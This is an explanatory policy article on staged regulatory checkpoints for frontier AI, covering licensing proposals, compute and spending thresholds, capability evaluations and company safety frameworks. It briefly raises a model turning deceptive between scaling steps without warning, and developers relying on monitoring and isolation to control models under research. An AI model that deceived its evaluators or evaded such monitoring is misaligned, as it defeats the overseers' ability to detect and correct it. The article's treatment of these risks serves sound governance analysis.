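# Regulatory checkpoints and staged oversight for AI systems as their capabilities grow

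## What staged oversight of AI is

Staged oversight of AI is a form of regulation in which the developer of a powerful AI system must present specified evidence at set checkpoints in the system's development and use, and may continue only if the evidence is sufficient. A checkpoint can come before training, during training, before the company's own staff use the system, or before its public release. The approach borrows from older regimes for medicines, nuclear plants and aircraft, in which companies deal with a regulator for years before they sell anything. Most proposals for AI apply it only to frontier models, the general-purpose models at or near the highest capability of their time. Engineers also use "checkpoint" to mean a saved copy of a partly trained model, which is more clearly called a "model snapshot".

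### From plan to release

A company building a new general-purpose model, one that can write, program and operate other software, starts with a plan and a budget. Its engineers decide how large the model will be, what data it will learn from and how many chips they need. These choices largely determine the training compute, which is the number of arithmetic operations used in training, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations). Before training begins, there is no model to test, but the company can already tell an outsider who asks how large the training run will be, what it expects the model to be able to do, and how it plans to protect the model from theft.

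The next stage is pretraining. The model starts as a very large set of random numbers, called weights. Software feeds it text and code and adjusts the weights so that it gets better at predicting the next token (a word or part of a word). This takes weeks or months, and the model can develop abilities that no one specified. Engineers save snapshots during training, and evaluators could test any of them. They would need to interpret the results carefully, because a model fresh from pretraining follows instructions badly and may look less capable than the finished system will be.

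Later training makes the raw model usable. Much of it is reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task, a person or a program scores the attempt, and the software adjusts the weights to make high-scoring behavior more likely. Developers use similar methods to train the model to refuse dangerous requests. Evaluators therefore need a version without the refusals to measure what the model can do, and the version with them to measure how safe the product is.

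The company tests the model throughout, most heavily near the end. Some tests measure the model's skill in areas such as biology or hacking. In others, called red-teaming, testers try to provoke harmful behaviour. By this late stage, staff may already be using the model to write code and run experiments. This is called internal deployment, and a regime that starts at public release does not cover it. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) observes that such early use blurs the line between developing a model and deploying it.

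A company that releases a model through a website or a paid API keeps the weights and can watch for misuse, restrict customers or withdraw the model. If it publishes the weights instead, anyone can download and modify them and nobody can recall them, so the last useful checkpoint comes before publication. Hosted models also keep changing after release, as the company trains them further, connects them to new tools and lets them work for longer without supervision. Carpenter and Ezell (2024) point out in *An FDA for AI?* that both further training and the software around a model can alter its risks. A regulator therefore has to decide when an update amounts to a new model.

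### The four parts of a checkpoint

Every checkpoint has a trigger, evidence, a decision and a consequence. The trigger is the measurable fact that starts the developer's obligations, such as the computing used, the money spent or a capability the system has shown. The evidence is what the developer must hand over or let others collect. The company itself, an outside assessor or an official then decides whether the evidence is sufficient, and the consequence follows from that decision.

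*The Frontier Scenario*, a fictional story by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, has all four. The group wrote it to illustrate a governance blueprint that it published in August 2026, and both the statute and the company in the story are invented. The company, Unicorn AI, has spent well over $100 million on training in a year and plans a training run at about four times the statute's compute threshold, so it can tell that the rules now apply. Later, it gives 45 days' notice before using a new model internally, and a federal team gets 30 days to test a version without the safeguards in an isolated environment. The team gets further on hacking tasks than Unicorn's own testers did, far enough to cross a capability threshold, the stated level of dangerous ability at which stronger safeguards are required. The government sends a findings letter, and Unicorn has seven days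 to respond with a plan. Under the safety framework that Unicorn itself wrote and filed, internal use stops while the company carries out the plan.

In the story, the company may proceed if the federal team finds nothing within 30 days, and only a written request for cause can extend that period. If the regulator is slow or understaffed, the company can therefore proceed without a thorough review. If the company had to wait for approval instead, a slow regulator would delay it. Americans for Responsible Innovation prefers the deadline because a checkpoint without one can delay a company indefinitely.

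Proposals that sound alike often differ in the decision and the consequence. Four common duties put very different amounts of power behind the evidence:

| Duty | What the developer does | What it can stop |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Notification | Tells an authority what it is about to do | Nothing by itself, though a waiting period gives someone with other powers time to act |
| Disclosure | Files or publishes information, such as test results | Nothing directly; customers, courts and journalists may react |
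| Audit | Lets an outsider check its claims and practices against a standard | Nothing, unless a law or contract attaches a consequence to failure |
| Licensing | Waits for permission | The activity itself, until the authority permits it |

A regulator can enforce any of the duties in the table with fines or orders, but Anderljung and colleagues noted that such enforcement punishes a breach after it has happened. A licence must be obtained before the activity begins. They would reserve licensing for the highest-risk activities, where there is evidence of possible large-scale harm and other approaches look inadequate, and they warned that premature rules could lock in requirements for a technology that regulators do not yet understand.

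Carpenter and Ezell use a narrower term, approval regulation, for a regime that combines mandatory testing with a veto based on the results. The US executive order of October 2023 did not meet that definition, because it required developers to report certain test results to the government but gave no official the power to veto a model. Carpenter and Ezell argue that testing and veto strengthen each other. A regulator that can block a product can dictate how companies test it, since they need acceptable results to win approval. A company with more products on the way also has reason to stay on good terms with the regulator. Reporting rules alone create much weaker incentives.

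Smith (2024), in *Licensing Frontier AI Development*, divides the process into hardware, training and deployment, and shows how each stage could require its own licence. For example, Microsoft would need a licence for the data centre, and OpenAI would need one to train a model there and another to offer it to customers. A government could instead issue a single licence at the outset, or license only deployment and refuse if the company had trained the model carelessly. Smith objects to reviewing deployment alone because a rival state could steal a dangerous model from a badly secured data centre before any review took place. Anderljung and colleagues add that some models may never go on sale, because the company uses them to produce other things it sells. Americans for Responsible Innovation would leave training runs unlicensed and review only finished models. This approach is lighter and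 easier to administer, but it needs some other way to keep models secure during training.

### Drugs, nuclear plants and aircraft

A drug company tests a new compound on animals first. In the United States, the compound then needs "investigational new drug" status before the company can study it in people. Phase I trials test for basic toxicity, usually in healthy volunteers. Phases II and III test safety and effectiveness in patients. The company then submits a very large dossier to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which decides whether to approve the drug for sale. The agency can later demand more studies, change the label or take the drug off the market.

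The principle that exposure grows with evidence carries over from drug trials to AI. A few volunteers take a drug before thousands of patients do, and a few dozen testers can use a model before millions of customers. The measurements carry over much less well. A drug is one identifiable molecule with a stated use, and its trial has an endpoint, such as a smaller tumour, while a general model has no single use and no endpoint. Drug regulators also know most of what can go wrong (they have studied liver damage for decades) and see enough cases to calculate probabilities, but the worst outcomes from AI have no such record. Carpenter and Ezell also point out that someone can steal and run an abandoned model, whereas an abandoned drug stays on the shelf.

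The mismatch between drug trials and AI testing is smaller for particular dangers. A test of whether a model can help a novice make a known pathogen has something close to an endpoint, which a test of whether the model is safe in general lacks. The useful part of the drug comparison is probably the toxicity trial, not the proof of effectiveness.

The drug system is also less strict than its admirers suppose. Carpenter and Ezell cite a study of drugs that the FDA approved in 2008. Five years later, companies had met only 26 of their 85 commitments to carry out follow-up studies. The system also took more than half a century to build. The 1906 US law let the government remove drugs from sale but not block new ones. Review before marketing came in the 1930s, and companies did not have to prove that their drugs were effective until 1962.

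The Nuclear Regulatory Commission traditionally approves a nuclear plant in two stages. The company first files a preliminary safety analysis of the site and design and obtains a construction permit. During construction, it completes the design, files a final safety analysis and applies for an operating licence, which it needs before it can load fuel. A later alternative combines the permit and the licence into one, but before the company can load fuel, the commission must still find that the plant has met acceptance criteria set in advance.

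Reactor licensing is the closest precedent for asking questions before a training run. A company must make its safety argument before spending the money, and the list of criteria lets both sides know beforehand what counts as a pass. But engineers can calculate much of a reactor's behaviour from its design, and nobody can yet work out a model's abilities from its training plan. AI also has no clear equivalent of fuel loading, because a half-trained model may already have dangerous abilities, whereas a half-built reactor contains no fuel. And unlike a reactor, a model can be moved across a border in minutes by copying its weights. Data centres are more like nuclear plants because they are large, expensive and hard to hide, which is one reason proposals so often attach their first duties to computing.

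An aircraft maker applies to the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) for a type certificate, which covers the aircraft's design. The two agree on which airworthiness rules apply, and the FAA writes special conditions for novel features that the rules do not cover. The maker then shows compliance through calculation, ground tests and flight tests. Production and each finished aircraft need separate certificates. Major design changes need new approval, and the FAA can order repairs to aircraft already in service.

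Type certification suits software fairly well because every copy of a model is identical until someone modifies it. The rule on design changes is a starting point for handling model updates. Anderljung and colleagues single out the experimental certificate, which lets a company fly an uncertified aircraft for testing under special restrictions. Limited internal use of an unreleased model could work the same way. However, AI lacks the numerical standards that aircraft certification relies on. For example, an airliner's structure must bear one and a half times the greatest load that engineers expect in service. No one can yet specify an equivalent load or safety margin for a language model.

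Anderljung and colleagues also mention the US rules on dangerous pathogens, under which most people who merely possess certain agents must register, pass security checks and accept inspections. Those rules may be a better guide to protecting stored weights than the rules for drugs, reactors or aircraft.

### The licensing debate of 2023 and the blueprint that followed

The nuclear comparison entered the political debate at a Senate Judiciary subcommittee hearing on 16 May 2023. Senator Lindsey Graham said that nobody can build a nuclear power plant without a commission's licence, and asked Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, whether AI tools should need licences too. Altman agreed, according to Tech Policy Press' *Transcript* of the session. Understanding AI's *Congress shouldn't rush into regulating AI* quotes his proposal for a new agency that would license any effort "above a certain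 scale of capabilities" and could take the licence away. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and critic of the industry, wanted independent scientists to examine systems before wide release in something like a clinical trial.

Christina Montgomery of IBM saw no need for a new agency, though under questioning she allowed that some tools might "potentially" need a licence. The Christian Science Monitor's *ChatGPT CEO to Congress* reported that IBM preferred "precision regulation", meaning rules for particular risky uses of AI. The disagreement is also about where the danger arises. Checkpoints during training make little sense if the danger lies in the use, because the right place for a review is then the hospital or bank using the AI. But if a model can be dangerous before anyone has chosen a use for it, review at the point of use comes too late.

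Anderljung and colleagues published their white paper that July. Within days, one of its contributors, Shahar Avin of the University of Cambridge, turned the general idea into a flow chart. In *Frontier AI Regulation Blueprint*, Avin (2023) called the chart a first draft and his own opinionated view, and invited readers to change it. The chart, titled *AI Regulation*, takes a model through six stages: before training, training for broad competence, specialisation, pre-deployment, a period of exclusive use by the developer, and the public domain.

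Before training, the computing provider turns away any developer on a sanctions list. For other developers, the next step depends on the model's expected risk. Low-risk models are exempt from the remaining steps, high-risk models need permission, and training a very high-risk model is a serious crime. A developer with permission assesses the risks, has an auditor review the assessment, and then trains a small first version called a "minimal viable model", which third-party evaluators examine. If it behaves in unexpected and risky ways, the developer stops, reports to the regulator, warns other researchers and funds work to understand the behaviour. Otherwise, the developer trains larger versions step by step, submitting snapshots to the evaluators until the model reaches its planned size, and must stop in the same way if new risks appear. There are similar stop points after specialised training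 and after the red-teaming that precedes release. After some years of exclusivity, an auditor assesses the model's safety given the state of the world at that time. If the auditor finds it safe enough, the model becomes open source. Otherwise, it passes to a national or international body.

Starting small is attractive because problems may appear while the model is still weak and easy to abandon. This works only if dangerous behaviour grows gradually enough for a test to catch it. Avin noted that the chart does not cover a model that becomes deceptive between one scaling step and the next without warning. It also leaves out military and intelligence use.

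Licensing soon lost its best-known supporter in industry. When Altman testified again in May 2025, he stressed American innovation and the need to avoid "a silly mistake", and Fortune (2025) judged the testimony very different from that of 2023. Interest in government review had returned by June 2026, when the White House issued an order on advanced AI and security, but the practical gaps remained. Avin's chart had marked a national regulator, risk thresholds and a licensing process as "not started", and a supply of qualified auditors as "in progress". In a critique of a proposed federal framework, the Institute for Security and Technology (2026) found that the framework's severe-risk evaluations and third-party audits depended on methods that do not yet exist.

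## What brings a model or a company under review

Most AI models are small and give a regulator little to worry about. A staged regime therefore needs a trigger that picks out the few worth reviewing, and most of the laws so far use training compute. A developer can estimate it from two choices that it makes before training begins:

C = 6 × N × D

In the formula C ≈ 6ND, C is the training compute in FLOP, N is the number of parameters (the model's individual weights) and D is the number of tokens in the training data. The 6 is approximately how many operations training takes per parameter for each token. Predicting the token takes about two, a multiplication and an addition, and working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more. For models that use only a fraction of their parameters for each token, N is the number in use.

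Training a model with 400 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes 6 × (4 × 10¹¹) × (1.5 × 10¹³), or 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP. That is 3.6 times the European Union's threshold of 10²⁵ and about a third of the 10²⁶ threshold in California and New York. These numbers are close to those of Meta's Llama 3 405B, for which the Austrian regulator RTR estimates about 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, according to the German trade article *GPAI Sicherheitsstandards*.

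An outsider can check such a figure from the hardware. Heim and Koessler calculate in *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) that one Nvidia A100 chip running at its full rated speed for a week performs 1.9 × 10²⁰ operations. The example would therefore need 16,000 of these chips for about 12 weeks, and longer in practice because chips rarely run at full speed. A data-centre operator knows how many chips a customer rented and for how long, so it could confirm a developer's claim without seeing the model or its data.

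### Why advocates call compute a filter

Heim and Koessler defend training compute as an "initial filter". Larger training runs tend to produce more capable models, a pattern researchers call scaling laws, and more capable models can do more harm when they fail or are misused. But compute is a crude guide to a model's abilities and an even cruder one to its dangers. Heim and Koessler would use a compute threshold to decide which developers must notify the regulator and test their models. The test results would then determine the safeguards. A regulator could also require precautions from the start, as long as the developer can drop them if they prove unnecessary.

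In *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, Pistillo, Van Arsdale and colleagues likewise call the threshold "a filter and a trigger for further scrutiny". They add that training runs of this size cost millions of dollars, so the threshold spares universities and small companies. Heim co-wrote both papers, so their agreement is weaker support than it looks.

If the filter catches a harmless model, its developer does some unnecessary testing, but a dangerous model that falls below the threshold gets no review at all. This is a reason to set the threshold low. However, a low threshold means more work for the regulator, which has few people able to do it. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, warn that broad coverage would draw those people away from the systems that most need attention.

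### The lines now in law

The first compute threshold came from President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023. Besides sharing test results, developers had to notify the government of training runs above 10²⁶ operations and report how they protected the weights. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, but state legislators kept its number. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison by the Center for Strategic and International Studies that runs to June 2026, gives the state tests:

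| Rule | Trigger | Status |
| --- | --- | --- |
| EU AI Act | More than 10²⁵ FLOP, or designation by the European Commission | In force |
| California SB 53 | More than 10²⁶ FLOP, and developer revenue of at least $500 million in the previous year | Signed September 2025 |
| New York RAISE Act | The same two tests as California | Signed December 2025 |
| Massachusetts S. 2630 | The same two tests as California | Bill, June 2026 |
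| Michigan HB 4668 | More than $5 million of compute for the model, and more than $100 million for the developer's models over 12 months | Bill, June 2026 |
| California SB 1047 | More than 10²⁶ FLOP, and more than $100 million of compute | Vetoed September 2024 |
| US Executive Order 14110 | More than 10²⁶ operations | Revoked January 2025 |

Illinois approved its own frontier AI law, SB 315, in 2026. It is structured much like the California and New York laws but requires outside evaluation.

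The EU's compute threshold is a tenth of the one in California and New York, so many more models exceed it. CSIS cites counts by Epoch AI, a research group that estimates the compute used to train notable models. In May 2026, Epoch listed three models above 10²⁶ FLOP (Grok 3, Grok 4 and GPT-4.5) and about fifteen between 10²⁵ and 10²⁶. All of them exceed the EU threshold, but on these figures the California and New York tests cover only xAI and OpenAI. Anthropic's Mythos is not among the three, although its restricted release in April 2026 prompted the White House to consider reviewing models before release. Epoch has little to base its estimates on when a company publishes little about a training run.

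*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) finds that existing regimes rely on compute figures from the developers themselves, and that none has an independent technical means of checking that a figure is accurate or that a developer has disclosed every relevant run. Regulators could in principle check a figure against the number of chips and the hours they ran, but no regime's rules include this check.

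Under Article 51 of the EU's AI Act, a model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP is presumed to have "high-impact capabilities" and therefore to pose systemic risk. Its provider must notify the Commission, evaluate the model, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. The provider can argue that its model lacks such capabilities, but it carries the burden of proof. According to Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), the Commission will consider how far the compute exceeds the threshold and anything else that affects the model's capabilities. If the Commission rejects the argument, the classification applies from the moment the model met the conditions, so waiting for a decision doesn't postpone the provider's obligations.

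A company that modifies someone else's model can also become responsible for it. The Commission's guidelines set the threshold at a third of the original training compute, according to the law firm Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline*. For the 400-billion-parameter example, that means more than 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP of further training. If the company can't find out how much compute was used to train a systemic-risk model, it uses a third of the legal threshold for systemic risk, or about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Modifications of this size are rare, so the rule doesn't apply to most businesses that adapt a model.

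### How a fixed line ages

Developers keep finding ways to get the same capability from less compute. If the compute required fell to a third each year, then after two years, matching the 400-billion-parameter model would take a ninth of the original 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, or 4 × 10²⁴. A developer could then build an equally capable model while staying below both the European and American thresholds.

The threefold rate is an assumption. Nobody can observe efficiency directly. Researchers infer it by comparing older and newer models that reach the same score, and the answer varies with the test they choose. The calculation is easy to repeat for other rates:

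| Yearly fall in compute needed | Compute needed after two years | Time until the same ability fits below 10²⁵ FLOP |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1.5-fold | 1.6 × 10²⁵ | 38 months |
| 2-fold | 9 × 10²⁴ | 22 months |
| 3-fold | 4 × 10²⁴ | 14 months |
| 10-fold | 3.6 × 10²³ | 7 months |

If the compute needed for the ability falls by a factor of more than about 1.9 a year, it drops below the EU threshold within two years. Someone who is very unsure of the rate can therefore still be fairly confident that models with the ability will fall below a fixed threshold, but cannot say whether this will take seven months or three years. The American thresholds have the same weakness. If the compute needed falls threefold a year, then in about eight months a developer could match a model that took 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP while staying below the state threshold.

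Improvements after pretraining can have a similar effect without any wait. Heim and Koessler cite estimates that these can add as much ability as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute. If the model in the example had none of these improvements, a developer who used them well could match it with 1.8 × 10²⁴ to 7.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP of pretraining.

Later, cheaper models don't need review for an ability that reviewers found harmless when it first appeared. But if reviewers found the ability dangerous, cheaper models with the same ability may be more worrying than the original, because they will come from more developers, some with weaker security.

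Meanwhile, the largest training runs have grown about fourfold a year. At that rate, a run of 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP would grow to 5.8 × 10²⁶ in two years, far above every threshold in force. A fixed threshold therefore covers more and more models while still missing capable ones trained with less compute, and no single number fixes both problems. Heim and Koessler accept that rising efficiency is a reason to lower a threshold, but they also give reasons to raise it: covered models may turn out to pose little risk, and cheaper computing brings in smaller developers who find the duties harder to bear.

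In *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold*, Bertuzzi (2025) reported for the news service MLex that France and Germany wanted a higher threshold to ease the burden on local firms. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and other experts also supported a revision. The European Commission can change the threshold itself through a delegated act, a form of secondary legislation, and must do so when the thresholds no longer reflect the state of the art (AI Act, Article 51, ai-act-law.eu).

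The Commission has prepared to change the threshold but has not changed it. Its research arm published six studies in autumn 2025, which included methods for calculating compute and a series of possible thresholds, according to Bertuzzi (2025), in *AI model developers see EU rules become clearer with scientific studies*. An internal note from early 2026 listed a review of the threshold among the year's priorities, as LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) reported. In April, Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, described the threshold as outdated and expected tens of models to pass it within months, but the Commission had still not committed to a change.

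The EU then amended the AI Act through the Digital Omnibus, which took effect on 27 July 2026. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) describes the main changes as later dates for high-risk systems, new prohibitions and stronger enforcement. In September, *Beyond Training* (2026) still listed 10²⁵ FLOP as the threshold in force. The Commission has been able to fine model providers since 2 August, so relying on an old threshold now has financial consequences.

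### What training compute leaves out

OpenAI's o1, released in September 2024, exposed a different problem. OpenAI used reinforcement learning to train the model to reason at length before answering, and it performed better with more time and computing power for each question. Ball and Ramakrishnan point out that the much smaller o1-mini could beat many frontier models at coding and mathematics, yet almost certainly fell below the 10²⁶ threshold in SB 1047, the California bill that Governor Newsom vetoed that month. Other leading developers soon adopted OpenAI's training method.

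Reinforcement learning makes the formula 6 × N × D less accurate because the model generates many attempts before it learns from any of them, and the formula, applied to the pretraining data, counts none of that compute. Heim and Koessler wanted regulators to count only pretraining compute. They reasoned that later training usually used about 1 per cent as much (14 per cent in the largest ordinary case they knew of), and that the scaling laws describe pretraining. A year later, Ball and Ramakrishnan reported industry estimates that later training took 10 to 20 per cent of total compute, and many observers expected that share to grow.

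The EU Act already counts compute from fine-tuning and from generating synthetic data. Including it leaves most models on the same side of each threshold. If later training makes up 20 per cent of the total, the 400-billion-parameter model rises from 3.6 × 10²⁵ to 4.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP and stays between the two thresholds. But a model with 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP of pretraining rises to just over 1.1 × 10²⁵ and crosses the EU threshold. The definition of training compute therefore affects the outcome only for models near a threshold, and the companies that build them have the most reason to interpret it favourably.

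Ball and Ramakrishnan list other questions legislators would have to settle. When a run fails and restarts from an earlier snapshot, does the repeated work count twice? If a model keeps learning while customers use it, does all of that use count as training? They also imagine a covered model that discovers a more efficient design, which its developer then uses to train a successor below the threshold. Legislators would have to decide whether the successor is also covered. Each question has several reasonable answers, and states could choose different ones.

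A larger gap is inference, the computing a model uses to produce answers. *Beyond Training* finds that every existing regime attaches duties to training compute and none to inference. Generating one token takes about two operations per parameter, so the example model would use as much computing to produce 45 trillion tokens as it did in training. A developer can also run hundreds of small models together on one task, and the group may be able to do things that no single member can.

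Advocates of the compute filter never claimed that compute separates dangerous models from safe ones, which is the claim these objections weaken. o1-mini is more serious evidence against the filter, because the filter's only purpose is to catch highly capable models, and it fails if it misses them. Even so, *Beyond Training* keeps compute thresholds to identify models worth examining at the training stage, and objects only to treating them as sufficient afterwards. That seems right, since no other number is available so early.

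### Money, and the company behind the model

Ball and Ramakrishnan would apply the duties to companies instead of models. Their sample text covers any developer that spent more than $1 billion on general-purpose AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. A spending threshold avoids most of the problems with counting operations, because failed runs cost money just as successful ones do. The list of companies at the frontier also changes more slowly than their models, and legislators without technical training can understand a budget.

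Ball and Ramakrishnan call their proposal entity-based regulation, and it concerns what the duties cover as well as the threshold. A developer might leave an important algorithm poorly guarded, or hire an employee who sabotages its safety systems, and a rule about the properties of models would cover neither failure. Two models can also be harmless apart but dangerous together, such as a skilled autonomous agent with no knowledge of biological weapons and a weaker model that has that knowledge. Ball and Ramakrishnan compare AI developers to banks, where a failure in the firm's processes can make a sound product risky overnight. A drug doesn't usually change in that way after it leaves the factory, so drug regulators can reasonably regulate each product separately.

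In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) also want reviewers to examine the whole company, including models it uses only internally. Ball and Ramakrishnan are among the paper's many contributors, but the case for company-wide duties is still strong, and it does not depend on a spending trigger. A law could use a compute threshold to select companies and then regulate everything they do at the frontier, a combination that Ball and Ramakrishnan mention.

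Financial triggers can miss small developers. In his veto message on SB 1047, Newsom wrote that smaller, specialised models might be as dangerous as the expensive ones the bill covered, or more so. The Chinese company DeepSeek gave legislators an example with its R1 model, which reportedly cost about $6 million, although the work leading up to it cost far more. CSIS suggests that Michigan's two cost tests may be aimed at this situation, since the $5 million test applies to a single model and the $100 million test to the year's work behind it. A revenue test can also miss a company that has raised billions from investors but hasn't yet sold anything.

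A law's coverage also depends on how it combines its tests. California and New York require both high compute and high revenue. A rich company that builds the later, more efficient version of the example at 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP therefore falls outside those laws and the EU presumption. The $1 billion spending test would still cover the company. A law could also apply when either compute or spending is high, which would cover a rich company with an efficient model and a less wealthy one with a very large training run. Neither test would cover a small company that builds the efficient version.

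### Measured ability and moving lines

Measured ability is closer to what a regulator cares about, but it comes too late to be the first trigger because there is nothing to test before training. Ball and Ramakrishnan also object that if finding a dangerous ability brings a company under regulation, the company has a reason not to look. This objection is much weaker when another trigger already requires the company to test. Capability thresholds therefore work better as a second stage, where they determine what a covered developer must do.

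Heim and Koessler also consider "effective compute", which adjusts the raw figure for better methods. At the threefold rate, the later model's 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP would count as 3.6 × 10²⁵, the same as the model it matches, so it would no longer fall below the threshold. But the adjustment depends on the rate of efficiency gains, which nobody knows well, and companies would dispute it in every close case.

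A threshold can also move with the frontier. Brundage and colleagues define frontier systems as those no more than a year behind the state of the art. The EU Act contains a similar idea alongside its fixed compute threshold. *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (2025) explains that Article 3(64) defines high-impact capabilities as those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models. A model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP can therefore still be well behind the leaders, which gives its provider grounds to contest the presumption.

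A threshold that moves as other models improve keeps the number of covered models manageable, but a model does not become less dangerous when others surpass it. One that can help someone make a pathogen can still do so after ten better models appear. Exempting older models from review makes sense only if society has become better at withstanding the harm they could do, through better defences or more competent institutions. A relative threshold is also hard for a company to apply, because it depends on rivals' unpublished work.

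Regulators can use designation to cover some models that numerical thresholds miss. *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (2026) argues that the European Commission could give this classification to ESM3, a biology model, even though training it took about 10²⁴ FLOP, a tenth of the EU threshold. Article 51(1)(b) lets the Commission designate a model whose capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of models above the threshold. While drafting SB 53, California legislators considered and then dropped a slower process, in which the attorney general would have reported on risky smaller developers and the legislature would have had to pass a new law before the state could cover them. The Commission can act more quickly, but it or its scientific panel must first notice the model, and they may have no reason to look at a small developer that keeps a model for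 its own use.

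## How a capability checkpoint is defined and tested

Compute and spending determine whose models get reviewed. Reviewers must then find out what a model can do and compare that with a level that someone has judged dangerous. The main difficulty is turning a feared outcome, such as a crippling cyberattack, into a score that two reviewers would interpret the same way.

### From a feared harm to a score

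The designers of a checkpoint begin with a harm scenario. Suppose they worry that a criminal gang with no skilled hackers will use a model to take over a hospital's network and demand a ransom. The gang would have to find a way in, steal passwords, move from one machine to the next and lock the most important systems. It can buy ransomware but can't run an intrusion from start to finish, so the designers should test whether a model could supply that ability.

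Under its Frontier Safety Framework, Google DeepMind identifies ways a model could cause severe harm, then defines the minimum ability the model would need to do so, which it calls a Critical Capability Level. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has two levels: High, for models that could make existing routes to severe harm easier, and Critical, for models that could open new ones. OpenAI defined severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage.

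Testers can't run the scenario itself, so they choose tasks that stand in for it. For an attack on a hospital, they can build an imitation network and have the model attack that. The substitutes are worse in biology. A written quiz on laboratory methods is easy to give, but someone who can answer every question may still fail at the experiment. Watching novices attempt harmless versions of the work, with and without the model's help, comes closer to the scenario but takes far longer.

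The designers then set a pass mark. A model passes by scoring below it, because a high score indicates dangerous ability. Suppose the gang could do serious damage with a model that completes the imitation intrusion in half its attempts. A pass mark of one half would be too high, because the testers may have missed some of the model's ability, the model may improve before they test it again, and safeguards take time to build. If the designers choose one attempt in five instead, the gap between a fifth and a half is the safety margin. Google DeepMind builds in a margin through "early warning evaluations", whose alert thresholds are meant to warn its staff before a model reaches a Critical Capability Level.

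The last step ties the score to a safeguard. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) describes an if-then rule with two measurements. A "key risk indicator" measures the danger, for example the share of intrusions that the model completes. A "key control indicator" measures the safeguard, for example the share of hacking requests that the developer's filters block. If the risk indicator reaches its threshold, the control indicator must reach its own threshold too. A developer that can't meet the control threshold should pause development or deployment until it can.

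The developer can set this out in a safety case, which is a structured, evidence-backed argument that an activity is acceptably safe in a given setting. Stelling and colleagues distinguish arguments that the model lacks the dangerous ability, that safeguards would prevent harm even if it had that ability, and that the model is unlikely to attempt harm. A developer can support the claim of inability with test scores alone. Once a model is too capable for that claim, the developer must show that the safeguards or the model's dispositions are reliable, which is much harder to measure.

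This procedure starts from a danger someone has already thought of. Most companies that Stelling and colleagues examined scored close to zero on commitments to look for unknown risks.

### The companies' frameworks and their changes in 2026

Anthropic published the first framework of this kind in September 2023, and 11 other companies have since adopted similar ones, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the Centre for the Governance of AI. The early versions contained a plain if-then promise. When Anthropic revised its policy in October 2024, it restated its commitment "not to train or deploy models unless we have implemented adequate safeguards".

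Anthropic dropped that pledge in version 3.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, which took effect on 24 February 2026. Semafor reported that month, in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The new policy separates what Anthropic recommends for the whole industry from what it will do alone, and an appendix covers commitments that depend on competitors. The policy now relies mainly on a Frontier Safety Roadmap, in which Anthropic sets itself safety goals, and on Risk Reports, in which it assesses the dangers of its models and argues that its safeguards are adequate.

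One roadmap goal shows how a developer can measure a safeguard. In February, Anthropic set a goal of building an internal method for finding ways around its chemical and biological weapons filters. The method had to find at least as much as all the participants in the company's bug bounty, a programme that pays outsiders for such discoveries. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) lists the goal as completed on 6 October 2026, ahead of its 1 January 2027 target, after a comparison with bounties run between April and September. The goal was specific enough that Anthropic could have failed to meet it, but Anthropic itself judged the result.

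GovAI concluded that honesty about constraints is better than commitments a company won't follow in practice. This is fair, because a regulator who relies on a promise that will break under pressure is worse off than one who never had it. But under the old policy, outsiders could say in advance what would make Anthropic stop. Now they have to wait for the company's own risk assessment and decide whether to believe it. Anthropic has since added some outside scrutiny. In April, it authorised its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects some of the company's directors, to request external reviews of Risk Reports and approve the reviewers. By July, the policy had reached version 3.4.

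In early August 2026, OpenAI said it could not rule out that GPT-6 Astra, then unreleased, had reached Critical, the highest level in its framework, for cyberattacks. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported on 18 August that the company was revising the framework and that its new monitoring added about 20 per cent in computing overhead. On 1 September, OpenAI announced that Astra was its first model to reach Critical, and it began releasing the model two days later.

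The level's requirements explain that sequence. Under the April 2025 framework, a model at the High level needs adequate safeguards before deployment, and a model at the Critical level also needs them during development. Neither level forbids release. OpenAI gave only a small group of testers access to Astra's full hacking abilities, and the public version refuses advanced hacking requests. OpenAI's finding about Astra's level is fairly credible because the company had a commercial reason to reach the opposite one. The same reasoning doesn't support its judgement that the safeguards were sufficient, since that judgement allowed it to release the model.

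By November, OpenAI had added more reviews around the levels. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes a safety review before a model can move from research to employee use, and another before it goes to outsiders. OpenAI relies mainly on isolation and monitoring during research, when it knows least about how the model will behave, and more on the model's own behaviour once the model has wider access.

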